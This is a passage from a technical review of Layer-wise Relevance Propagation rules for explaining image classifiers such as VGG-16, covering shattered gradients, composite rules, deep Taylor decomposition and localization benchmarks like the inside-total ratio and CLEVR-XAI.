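The same toy network, without the bias, also shows why the gradient is a poor basis for an explanation. When $x_2$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 with $x_1$ held at 2, the score falls only from 9.6 to 8.9, but the second hidden neuron switches on and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ jumps from −4 to −13. The LRP-0 shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ go from 12 and −2.4 to 18 and −9.1.

A deep network has many such switches. Sixt and Landgraf note that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, which leaves each region tiny. Balduzzi and colleagues described the consequence in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). They found that the correlation between gradients at different inputs decays exponentially with depth in plain feedforward networks, until the gradients resemble white noise. The skip connections in residual networks slow this decay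 considerably. Their theory concerns networks at initialization, so it doesn't give the amount of noise in a trained VGG-16, but it does suggest that the argument against uniform LRP-0 is weaker for a residual network than for a plain one of the same depth.

For trained networks, researchers have mostly relied on how the maps look. Samek's 2019 slides, *Meta-Explanations, Interpretable Clustering & Other Recent Developments*, describe Gradient×Input explanations as noise. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the speckled look of their uniform LRP-0 maps for VGG-16 to shattering. *AttnLRP* (2024) also reports noisy gradients and low measured faithfulness for the method.

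The gradient correctly describes how an extremely small change to the image would affect the score. But someone who asks why the castle scored 11.0 usually wants an explanation of the whole score, and a slope that holds only within a tiny region is a poor guide to that.

### How the other rules reduce the jumps

If LRP-0 stays in the upper layer of the toy network and another rule replaces it in the lower one, the result is a very small composite. These are the shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ on either side of the switch:

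| Rule in the lower layer | Shares at $x_2 = 0.6$ | Shares at $x_2 = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 12.0 and −2.4 | 18.0 and −9.1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 10.9 and −2.2 | 11.8 and −3.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 11.4 and −1.8 | 12.3 and −3.4 |
| Z-plus | 9.6 and 0 | 9.2 and −0.3 |

At $x_2 = 0.7$, the second hidden neuron has contributions of −2 and 2.1, which total 0.1, and a relevance of −0.3. LRP-0 divides the relevance by the total to get −3. This ratio stays the same as the total approaches zero, because the relevance shrinks in proportion, so the neuron sends down messages of 6 and −6.3 almost as soon as it activates. The other rules have denominators of about 0.6 (epsilon and gamma) or 2.1 (z-plus), which don't vanish with the total, so their messages grow gradually from zero.

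This is a real argument against LRP-0 in the lower layers of a deep ReLU network, and it needs only arithmetic. But at $x_2 = 0.6$, z-plus gives $x_2$ no relevance, although setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the score from 9.6 to 22, partly by switching on the third hidden neuron. LRP-0's −2.4 is also a bad guide to that increase. The argument also doesn't favour one of the three steadier rules over the others, or explain why the rule should change more than once between output and input.

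### The 2019 argument, layer by layer

In their overview chapter, Montavon and colleagues gave reasons for the rule they recommend at each depth. Near the output, VGG-16 has two dense layers of 4,096 neurons each for 1,000 classes, or about four neurons per class in each layer. Each neuron is therefore likely to help recognize several classes, so the evidence for "castle" and "church" is entangled. The chapter recommends LRP-0 for these layers because it stays close to the function the network computes. If a neuron is evidence for "church" and against "castle", LRP-0 keeps its negative contribution to "castle", whereas z-plus would discard it.

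According to the chapter, concepts are better separated in the middle layers, but stacking many layers and reusing the same weights across the image introduce spurious variations. The epsilon rule filters these out and keeps the strongest factors, as long as epsilon is larger than in most toolkit presets.

The lower layers have the same problem, but the chapter recommends the gamma rule for them because it tends to spread relevance over a whole feature, whereas LRP-0 would pick out individual pixels. A reader can recognize a highlighted window or turret more easily than scattered dots. At the pixels, the chapter uses the box rule because an input value of zero no longer means that a feature is absent.

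The arguments for LRP-0 and epsilon are about matching what the network computes, while the argument for gamma is largely about what people find easy to read. Both aims are legitimate, but a more readable map isn't necessarily more accurate. Sixt and Landgraf reasonably call the properties behind the argument rather vague, since "entanglement" and "spurious variations" come without a measurement that users could apply to decide where to switch rules. They also quote the chapter's own conclusion, which advises users to inspect their network's layers and ask people which explanation they find most understandable.

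Montavon and colleagues then compared the rules on VGG-16, using the castle photograph. They judged the uniform LRP-0 map too complex, with many local artefacts and too little focus on the castle. Uniform epsilon kept to the castle but was too sparse to read easily. Uniform gamma gave a fuller, more readable map but also highlighted unrelated things such as a lamp post. The composite highlighted the castle's features fully, and they considered it faithful and understandable.

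All of these verdicts come from looking at heatmaps of one photograph. "Faithful" here means that the highlighted areas are the ones a person would expect to matter for "castle". The comparison is a fair illustration of how the rules behave, and the differences fit the formulas, since epsilon thins the map out and gamma fills it in. But the lamp post counts against uniform gamma only if the network didn't use it. The network may have used it, because castles and street furniture appear together in photographs, and the comparison doesn't test whether removing the lamp post changes the score.

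### Composites in use before anyone measured them

Mixing rules was already established practice when the chapter appeared in September 2019. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues mixed rules in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017), where they examined how several networks classified photographs of faces and how pretraining and image alignment affected what they relied on. Hägele and colleagues (2019) used LRP heatmaps in *Resolving Challenges in Deep Learning-Based Analyses of Histopathological Images Using Explanation Methods* to look for biases in classifiers of tumour tissue.

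Both groups wanted to learn about their classifiers and data, and a rule mixture that gave legible maps was good enough for that. Neither group was trying to show that the mixture was better than a uniform rule. Their successes show that composites can be useful for finding problems, but they might have found the same problems with other rules.

The chapter's recommendation formalized what a fairly small and overlapping group of researchers had already been doing. Lapuschkin, Binder and Samek helped write both the chapter and the age and gender study. The recommendation wasn't based on the localization measurements by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which were published in October 2019, a month after the chapter.

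Huang et al. (2021) later built a tool for choosing rules by eye, described in *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models*. Users divide a convolutional network into segments and configure LRP for each one. This makes experimenting much easier, but it also makes it easier to keep adjusting the rules until the map looks the way the user expects.

### Deriving the rules from root points

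The formal theory behind many of these rules is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2017. A first-order Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its value and gradient there. Suppose one can find a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which the score is zero, in the same linear region as the image. Then

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

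and each term can serve as a pixel's relevance. The terms add up to the score, and they have a clear meaning, which is how much each pixel's departure from the root point contributed.

Doing this for a whole network is difficult. A root point may differ from the image by an imperceptible adversarial change, which would make the explanation useless. Searching for a better one can be a hard optimization problem, and the gradient is shattered anyway. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It starts from the neuron's actual inputs and moves in some direction $v$ until the neuron's total reaches zero. The share of each input is then

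$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{w_{jk} v_j}{\sum_j w_{jk} v_j} R_k$$

The direction determines the rule. LRP-0 comes from shrinking all inputs in proportion, which leads to the origin in a neuron without a bias. The z-plus rule comes from shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. The gamma rule comes from shrinking all inputs, but shrinking those with positive weights faster by a factor of $1 + \gamma$. The box rule, which applies to pixels, comes from moving pixels with positive weights towards their lowest value and pixels with negative weights towards their highest.

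The neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3 has a total and a relevance of 2, so each contribution at the root point is the original contribution minus its share of the relevance.

| Rule | A at the root | B at the root | C at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.23 | −1.15 |
| Z-plus | 2.4 | 0.6 | −3 |
| Flat | 3.33 | 0.33 | −3.67 |
| Division by absolute size | 3 | 0.75 | −3.75 |

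Every row sums to zero, so every row is a root, and the root a rule compares the neuron's state with helps explain what the rule measures. LRP-0 compares it with a state in which no input is present. Z-plus compares it with a state in which the inhibiting input is unchanged and the exciting inputs are reduced until they just cancel it.

The last row is a problem because division by absolute size also has a root point, and that point needs no negative activations. This is the counterexample from Bach and colleagues that credits C for activity it reduced. For a single neuron with nonzero weights, one can get any set of shares that adds up to the relevance by setting each $v_j$ to the desired fraction divided by the weight. Restricting the root to allowed activations rules out some of these choices, but evidently not all the bad ones.

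Extending the theory from one neuron to a network requires another assumption. A hidden neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, so the theory treats that relevance as the neuron's activation times a positive constant. The constant cancels out of the formula, so the rules for one neuron apply at every layer. In a composite, LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in the dense layers often gives an active neuron negative relevance. The constant would then have to be negative, which the assumption doesn't allow, although the formula still works.

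### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf's main result shows that the theory has a problem whether its root points stay fixed or move with a layer's input. If they stay fixed under small changes to the input, the whole layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the image and its root point. With a root at zero, this is Gradient×Input, which the theory was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the relevance also depends on how they move. The theory does not restrict that movement, so with suitable root points it could justify any explanation.

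They also prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region in which a root point is valid. The root point must still lie in the linear region that the network defines around the input, and the usual rules don't ensure that it does. To test whether it does in practice, they built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and computed root points for 1,000 random inputs under LRP-0, gamma, z-plus and a rule based on squared weights. Under all four rules, some root points had a different gradient from the input and therefore lay outside its region. Some produced exactly the same output as the input, so they can't account for that output.

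Sixt and Landgraf used a small untrained network only to refute a general guarantee, and it is enough for that. It doesn't show how far off the root points are in a trained VGG-16, though they expect the problem to get worse with depth. Smooth activation functions don't easily fix the problem, because each further layer then introduces a higher-order derivative. The claim that the theory can justify anything applies to the theory, not to LRP software, which uses a short list of fixed rules and can't produce arbitrary heatmaps.

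Some later work relied heavily on the theory. *Relevance CAM* (2021) states that deep Taylor decomposition proves LRP robust to shattered gradients. This can't be true of LRP in general, because the theory also covers LRP-0, which reproduces the gradient exactly. The theory also didn't lead directly to composites. The 2017 version recommended z-plus for every layer except the first, and two years later the overview chapter used the same framework to support a mixture of LRP-0, epsilon and gamma.

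In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that maps from most modified backpropagation methods don't depend on the weights of later layers. Arras, Osman and Samek answered with a partial defence in *CLEVR-XAI* (2022), a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple objects. Uniform z-plus located the relevant objects well there, and they suggested that the problem might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar model and compared 1,000 maps. The z-plus map changed with the question but looked the same for a wrong answer as for the right one, so the defence doesn't hold for that rule even in that kind of network.

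Composites answer this complaint better, because LRP-0 near the output makes the map depend on the class. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge this but object that it relies on distant parts of the image mixing little before the dense layers, as they do in convolutional networks. This use of LRP-0 is also an engineering fix that the theory didn't predict.

The theoretical case that still holds is narrower than the 2019 literature suggests. The equivalence with Gradient×Input is exact, and the fading of messages near a switch is a good reason to prefer epsilon, gamma or z-plus to LRP-0 in the lower layers. Deep Taylor decomposition also interprets each rule at a single neuron, which is particularly helpful for choosing bounds at the pixels. It doesn't establish that a composite explains the network correctly, and it gives no reason to prefer EpsilonPlus to EpsilonGammaBox.

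### What a heatmap can show by looking right

The pictures probably did more than the theory to popularize composites. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give a typical example using an image that VGG-16 scores for both "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". They explain each class with uniform LRP-0, uniform alpha-beta and several other methods, alongside three versions of a composite that differ in how much of the network uses the flat rule. The maps from the uniform rules barely change between cat and dog.

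Visual inspection can reveal some failures without a metric. One is a map that is mostly speckle. Another is when two classes have clearly different scores for different reasons, but their maps look the same. Inspection is also a quick check for software errors, such as a blank map from the flat rule in a dense layer.

It is much weaker as evidence that a map is right. Sixt and Landgraf point out that this kind of check is circular. People use these methods because they don't know how the network reached its answer, so they can't compare the map with the true reason and instead compare it with what they would have looked at themselves. The *CLEVR-XAI* maps matched what a person would have looked at because they marked the correct object, but they would have marked it for a wrong answer too, which someone who saw only the map for the correct answer couldn't have noticed.

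Choosing rules by how their heatmaps look is most misleading when the model is faulty, which is also when explanations matter most. Suppose a tumour classifier relies on a staining artefact at the edge of the slide. An accurate heatmap would highlight the edge and look wrong, so someone judging by appearance would prefer a rule that highlights the cells and would miss the fault. Users can introduce the same bias through the gamma rule's parameter by raising it until the map is as smooth as they like.

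Heatmaps are more useful as a source of hypotheses. In Montavon's coding guide, the composite map for the castle marks a traffic sign in blue, as evidence against "castle". This is plausible, since VGG-16 also scores the photograph at about 7.1 for both "street sign" and "traffic light". For a handwritten 3, the guide's map highlights two empty areas beside the digit, which Montavon interprets as places where ink would probably turn the 3 into an 8. Both readings could be tested quickly by painting out the sign or filling in the gaps and running the network again. The guide does neither, and without such tests the colours show only what the chosen rules assigned to those pixels.

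## Localization of objects in photographs

One way to judge heatmaps other than by eye is to measure how much of the relevance falls on the object the network should recognize. Several large photo collections include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects, so a program can measure this on thousands of images. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used this test to make the first quantitative comparison between composites and uniform rules.

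### The inside-total ratio

Their measure, the inside-total ratio µ, is the positive relevance inside an object's bounding box divided by all the positive relevance in the image. A weighted version, µw, multiplies µ by the size of the image relative to the box:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $R$ is a sum of positive relevance and $S$ is an area in pixels. If a heatmap spread its relevance evenly over the image, µ would equal the fraction of the image that the box covers, and µw would be 1. So µw is the ratio of the relevance inside the box to the relevance an even spread would put there.

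Suppose a bird's box covers 10% of one photograph and contains 40% of the positive relevance, so µ = 0.4 and µw = 4. A bus's box covers 80% of another and contains 90%, so µ = 0.9 and µw is about 1.1. If a different rule moved another 10% of the relevance into either box, the average µ of the two photographs would rise by 0.05, but the average µw would rise by 0.5 for the bird and only 0.06 for the bus. Small objects therefore dominate µw. Kohlbrenner and colleagues intended this because small objects are harder to locate, while almost any heatmap has a high µ when the box fills most of the image.

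### The networks and the occlusion check

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested CaffeNet on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs that often show several kinds of object. They made one heatmap per class present in each of about 10,000 images, which gave about 15,000 measurements. They also tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which have one labelled class each. In both cases they explained the correct class, whether or not the network had predicted it.

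Both networks were trained to name the objects in photographs, not to locate them, so they might have relied on the surroundings. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues painted over either the inside or the outside of each box with the average colour of the training images and recorded how far the class score fell. Covering the object consistently lowered the score more than covering the surroundings, especially for small objects, and they concluded that both networks rely mainly on the object.

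### Results

The study's composites follow the arrangement already common in the literature. Except for differences in epsilon, they match four of Zennit's presets, named in brackets.

| Rules | VOC µw | VOC µ | ImageNet µw | ImageNet µ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat input (EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat) | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 (EpsilonAlpha2Beta1) | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
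| Composite, α = 1 (EpsilonPlus) | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat input (EpsilonPlusFlat) | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Uniform alpha-beta, α = 2 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Uniform z-plus (α = 1) | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform LRP-0 | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The later version of the paper mislabels the second ImageNet row. It attributes the 1.797 result to uniform alpha-beta with α = 2, so its ImageNet results list that rule twice, with different numbers, and omit the composite with α = 2 and no flat rule. The first version attributes 1.797 to the composite, which must be right, because the study tested that composite and the uniform rule's other row has 1.702. The later label makes it look as if a uniform rule beat both composites with α = 1.

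Kohlbrenner and colleagues concluded that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods. This is true on VOC, where all four composites beat every uniform rule on both measures, usually by a wide margin. They also beat guided backpropagation (µw = 1.943), a version of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

The ImageNet results are much closer. The composite with α = 1 scores 0.002 higher than uniform alpha-beta with α = 2 on µw, but lower on the unweighted µ (0.690 versus 0.706). Three of the four composites have a lower µ than both uniform alpha-beta rules. Only the composite with α = 2 and the flat rule has a higher µ than both, at 0.714, and guided backpropagation is just below it at 0.710.

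The composite with α = 1 leads narrowly on µw because of small objects. For boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, its µ is 0.347, against 0.332 for uniform alpha-beta with α = 2. When the limit rises to half the image, the uniform rule is ahead, 0.496 to 0.489. The composite's lead on ImageNet therefore depends on weighting small boxes heavily. That weighting is reasonable, because it is hard to tell how precise a heatmap is when the object fills the frame.

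Kohlbrenner and colleagues also wrote that using a composite has more effect than fine-tuning a rule's parameters. Their VOC results support this, but their ImageNet results don't. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, replacing a uniform alpha-beta rule with the corresponding composite adds about 0.095 to µw, and raising α from 1 to 2 adds about the same (0.093), with or without the composite.

### Why the two datasets disagree

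Uniform LRP-0 does better than both uniform alpha-beta rules on VOC but worse than both on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor ImageNet result to gradient shattering, citing the greater depth of VGG-16 (21 layers by their count) compared with CaffeNet (13). They say the uniform alpha-beta rules do poorly on VOC because these rules mark every object in the picture, whatever its class.

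The second explanation fits the measure well. Suppose a dog and a cat each cover 20% of a photograph. A heatmap that divides its relevance equally between the animals gets µ = 0.5 for both "dog" and "cat", while a class-discriminative map could get close to 1 for each. If the photograph had only a dog, marking every animal would not lower the score. ImageNet has one labelled class per image, so this weakness mostly doesn't show up there.

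Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't separate them because its two experiments differ in the network, the photographs, the number of labels per image and the software. Running VGG-16 on VOC, or CaffeNet on ImageNet, would have shown whether depth or the number of objects matters more.

The flat rule also has an uneven effect. With α = 2 it raises µw from 2.475 to 2.716 on VOC and from 1.797 to 1.902 on ImageNet. With α = 1 it lowers µw slightly on VOC and makes no visible difference on ImageNet. A likely reason is that α = 2 produces a lot of positive and negative relevance side by side. The flat rule sums the relevance of overlapping patches, so neighbouring values of opposite sign cancel, and less positive relevance from the background enters µ. With α = 1 there is less to cancel, and the rule mainly blurs relevance slightly across the edge of the box. CaffeNet's first filters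 are 11 pixels wide, against 3 for VGG-16, which would explain why the blur visibly lowers µw only on VOC.

The results therefore support choosing EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat over the better-known EpsilonPlusFlat for its localization score, at least for these two networks. The study has no result for EpsilonGammaBox, because it tested neither the gamma rule nor the box rule.

### Later measurements

The most recent comparison covers only uniform rules, but it agrees with the ImageNet ranking. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, explained VGG-16's predictions for 200 photographs of cats and dogs and measured the share of absolute relevance inside the animal's outline. The share was 74% for LRP-0, 82% for z-plus, and 86% for a variant of alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1. The variant differs from the ordinary rule only at neurons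 whose contributions all have the same sign, where it prevents relevance from being created or lost. A random map scored 58%, the same as the average share of the picture covered by the animal.

This test uses outlines instead of boxes and counts negative relevance as well as positive, yet the three rules rank in the same order as on ImageNet. LRP-0's poor localization on VGG-16 therefore probably doesn't depend on a single measure. However, each photograph shows a single large animal, so the test is no better than ImageNet at exposing a rule that marks every object.

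*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* also used object masks to compare its new rule with alpha-beta. In one example, 87% of the pixels that the new rule ranked highest for VGG-16 fell inside the mask, against 35% for alpha-beta. On ResNet-50, a residual network, the figures were 97% and 58%. But the alpha-beta setting, judging by its label, set both α and β to 0.5 in the convention with a plus sign. That setting assigns positive relevance to inhibiting inputs. In the neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3, C would get half of the relevance, more than A. No preset uses this setting, so the result is weak evidence of how the new rule would compare with a composite.

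The broadest comparison of presets is an older one by Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They tested EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 against uniform z-plus on seven networks, using bounding boxes for 50 ImageNet classes and object outlines from Pascal VOC 2012. They included VOC because ImageNet objects tend to be in the middle of the picture, where a method that always points at the centre would score well.

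They measured localization in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance inside the object, so it is close to µ. Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the object contains and gives the fraction that lie inside it. If the object has 5,000 pixels, for example, and 2,000 of the 5,000 most relevant pixels are inside it, the rank accuracy is 0.4. These are the VOC results for four of the networks after canonization, with mass accuracy first and rank accuracy second:

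| Network | Uniform z-plus | EpsilonPlus | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.34 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.35 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 0.41 |

After canonization, EpsilonPlus matched or beat uniform z-plus on both measures and both datasets for the VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet models. The gains were often small. On the ImageNet boxes, for example, VGG-16's mass accuracy rose only from 0.70 to 0.71. The exception was DenseNet, in which each block passes its output to all later blocks. On the VOC outlines, uniform z-plus had better rank accuracy for both DenseNets that Pahde and colleagues tested.

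EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 usually had the highest mass accuracy, in line with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' results for α = 2. But after canonization, its rank accuracy on the VOC outlines was no higher than that of uniform z-plus for any of the seven networks. The two measures can disagree because a map that puts 90% of its relevance on a few very strong pixels inside the object has a high mass accuracy even if it ranks all the other pixels badly. The EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 maps were the sparsest of the three for VGG-16. µ also measures mass, so the lead Kohlbrenner and colleagues found for α = 2 might shrink or disappear under a rank measure. However, Pahde and colleagues didn't use the flat rule, so they never tested the exact composite that did best in 2019.

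On EfficientNet, the preset did worse than uniform z-plus on both measures on VOC after canonization. Pahde and colleagues call the preset suboptimal for that family of networks.

Canonization sometimes mattered more than the choice of rules. For DenseNet-121 on the ImageNet boxes, it raised the mass accuracy of uniform z-plus from 0.53 to 0.73, while the three methods differed by at most 0.08 afterwards. For EfficientNet-B0, it raised EpsilonPlus from 0.69 to 0.79 and lowered uniform z-plus from 0.79 to 0.72, reversing their ranking. A comparison of presets on a network with batch normalization is therefore informative only if the paper reports whether the researchers canonized the network.

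Pahde and colleagues also supplied some of the missing evidence on the gamma rule. They divided VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16, into lower, middle and upper convolutional layers and dense layers, and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each group. They tested every combination with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 configurations. High values in the lower layers appeared to help on every metric, including localization, and gave less noisy heatmaps. This supports the 2019 advice to strengthen positive contributions near the input. It gives less support to EpsilonGammaBox's single value of 0.25, because the best γ depended on the depth and the metric. The search also doesn't establish an advantage for gamma over EpsilonPlus, because the gamma rule is already close to z-plus at γ = 10.

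### From localization to faithfulness

Kohlbrenner and colleagues also concluded that composites better represent the model's reasoning. They argue that an ideal model would base its prediction only on the object, so a good explanation of a good model should place its relevance on the object. The occlusion check is meant to show that the two networks are close enough to this ideal.

It establishes only that the object mattered more than the surroundings on average. The surroundings could still have supplied a fair part of the score. If 70% of a network's evidence for "boat" comes from the boat and 30% from the water, a heatmap that puts 70% of its relevance on the boat is right, but an incorrect heatmap that puts 95% there has a higher µ. The measure can identify a map whose relevance is mostly off the object, as is often the case when LRP-0 is applied to every layer of VGG-16. Among maps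 that already favour the object, a higher µ may or may not mean a more accurate explanation.

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, every LRP method tested scored poorly on the ice cream class, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that the networks were not using what a person would expect, such as the ice cream itself. That may well be true, but then a low score for one rule on any other class could also mean that the network uses something other than the object, not that the rule is at fault. Deciding between these explanations requires a separate test, such as covering the ice cream and running the network again.

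Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, make the same objection to bounding boxes, because networks are known to use context. They examine an alternative that combines four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measures the share of positive relevance that falls in the cell of the explained class. Relevance spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. Relevance on the water around a boat counts as correct, because the water is in the same cell as the boat. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

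In grid tests with VGG-19 and ResNet-152, Rao and colleagues found that LRP could outperform every other method they tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. The results were also sensitive to the architecture and to how the model was formulated. These findings support tuning composites for each network more than they support any default. Grid tests can still penalize an accurate heatmap. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, fur in one cell may raise the score for the breed in the other, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would lose points.

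Because µ counts only positive relevance, it also depends on whether positive and negative values cancel before the count. A map with 10 units of positive relevance on the object, 5 on the background and −5 next to those 5 has a µ of 0.67. If the background values cancelled first, as they might under the flat rule, µ would be 1, although the total relevance of each region would be the same. This matters a great deal for LRP-0 on VGG-16, because Gibaru and Nyiri found that half of the relevance in its maps was negative and that the signs alternated from pixel to pixel. The measure also ignores correctly placed negative relevance, so a composite that correctly marks a cat as evidence against "dog" scores the same as one that leaves the cat blank.

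A map can score well even if it hardly depends on the class. For each of 50 photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri compared the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up. Under uniform z-plus and the alpha-beta variant, the two maps' pixel rankings were almost identical, with a correlation that rounds to 1.00. These rules located the animals best, but they evidently do not show what made the network choose one breed over another. VOC is a better test because a class-independent map loses points whenever two classes appear in the same photograph. The composites' large lead on VOC is therefore more informative than their small lead on ImageNet.

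Localization can also be adjusted directly. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes alpha-beta as a game between two players and adds a temperature parameter. A temperature of 1 gives the usual rule, and lower temperatures send more relevance to the largest contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and contributions of 4 and 1, z-plus splits the relevance into 1.6 and 0.4, while a temperature of 0.5 splits it into about 1.88 and 0.12. The researchers picked a configuration by its localization score, and one adaptation of this kind located objects better than every other method they tried on a vision transformer. The network's computation is the same at every temperature, so the localization score can't show which temperature best describes it.

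The rules in the convolutional layers may contribute less to localization than the preset names suggest. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show that a composite still produces a coarse map of where the object is when it uses the flat rule, which ignores the weights, in all of VGG-16's convolutional layers. The backward pass reaches the dense layers first, and they determine which positions in the last feature map matter. Rao and colleagues also found that some differences between explanation methods nearly disappeared when they applied all the methods at the same layer. A high µ may therefore mostly reflect the LRP-0 or epsilon rule that all the LRP presets use near the output.

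## Tests in which the relevant input is known by construction

Researchers can avoid much of the doubt about which parts of a photograph are relevant by generating the images themselves. They choose which object holds the answer, make the background a uniform grey, and pick the other objects at random. The rendering software also supplies the exact outline of every object.

These tests still assume that the trained network uses the intended evidence. High accuracy makes this more likely, because a network that ignored the relevant object could do no better than chance. But high accuracy doesn't rule out partial shortcuts, such as inferring an object's shape from its shadow. A low score can therefore result from the propagation rule or from the network's use of other evidence.

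Three studies of this kind compared LRP rules, and their rankings conflict. Using z-plus in every hidden layer gave the best result in one and the worst in another.

### One relevant object among several

Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, adapted CLEVR, which generates computer-drawn scenes and questions about them. They later expanded their test into the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, which has 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects of varying shape, colour, size and material. Each of its 39,761 simple questions is about a property of one object, such as the material of a tiny cyan sphere, and the correct mask is that object's outline. Another 100,000 questions are more complex and can involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations.

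The benchmark uses mass accuracy and rank accuracy, which Pahde and colleagues also applied to photographs. The target object covers about 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so a heatmap with the same relevance everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. A heatmap that spread its relevance evenly over all the objects, whatever the question, would get about 0.16.

The network was a Relation Network, which processes the image with four convolutional layers and the question with a recurrent network. Four fully connected layers then process each pair of positions in the last feature map together with the question. The network adds up the results for all pairs, and three more fully connected layers turn the sum into an answer. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

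Osman and colleagues tried the epsilon rule (with ε = 0.001) and z-plus, separately and in two mixtures. They also tried three rules at the input: box, flat and w-squared, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. They published scores for two configurations and described the others only in words.

| Rules | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
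| Z-plus in all hidden layers, box at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Epsilon in the last three layers, z-plus below, box at the input | equal to the best or slightly lower | equal to the best or slightly lower |
| Epsilon in all fully connected layers, z-plus in convolutional layers | consistently lower | consistently lower |
| Epsilon in every layer | very low | very low |

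The second row appears in their results as Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to uniform z-plus. The flat and w-squared rules did not beat the box rule at the input, but there are no figures for the comparison.

Uniform epsilon, in the last row, probably scored no higher than 0.43 for mass and 0.31 for rank. With such a small constant, it nearly reproduces Gradient×Input, and those were the scores of the best Gradient×Input variant.

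The winning configuration is technically a composite because it has a special rule at the input, but it uses a single rule in all hidden layers, as recommended in the 2017 paper on deep Taylor decomposition. It leads uniform z-plus by 0.05 in mass accuracy and 0.03 in rank accuracy. On the complex questions, with the strictest mask, the leads are 0.04 and 0.02. For target objects with more than 1,000 pixels, both configurations have a rank accuracy of 0.73.

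The box rule's gain seems to come from putting less relevance on the background. Osman and colleagues also measured the share of relevance that fell on any object, and subtracting the target's share gives the share on other objects. With box at the input, 85% of the relevance falls on the target, 11% on other objects and 4% on the background. With z-plus throughout, the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. The ratio of target to other objects is almost the same in both cases, so the map didn't separate the target from other objects any better with box.

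EpsilonPlus assigns rules by layer type, so on this kind of network it would use epsilon in all seven fully connected layers. That is the mixture in the fourth row, which did consistently worse. The mixture in the third row uses epsilon only in the last three and does about as well as the best one. The network applies the other four, in the middle, to one pair of positions after another, much as a convolutional layer applies its filter to each patch. These four layers seem to need the rule that the preset assigns to convolutional layers.

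Pahde and colleagues made the same distinction, using presets for photographs but a custom composite for a Relation Network. Following CLEVR-XAI, they built that composite with the z-plus rule in the linear layers and the box rule at the input.

Osman and colleagues assumed that the network mainly uses the target object, whatever the question. They checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. If it relied on something else for other questions, mass accuracy should be clearly higher on the colour questions. For the best LRP configuration, it rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, so they concluded that their assumption was right. This is slightly circular, because the check relies on the heatmaps it is supposed to validate. The random attributes are a better argument for the assumption, since little outside an object can reveal its colour or material.

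The assumption may not hold when the network answers incorrectly. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and the heatmaps highlighted a nearby brown cylinder. Every explanation method scored 0.0 on this question, although the heatmaps had probably identified what the network used. Osman and colleagues therefore scored heatmaps only for questions the network answered correctly.

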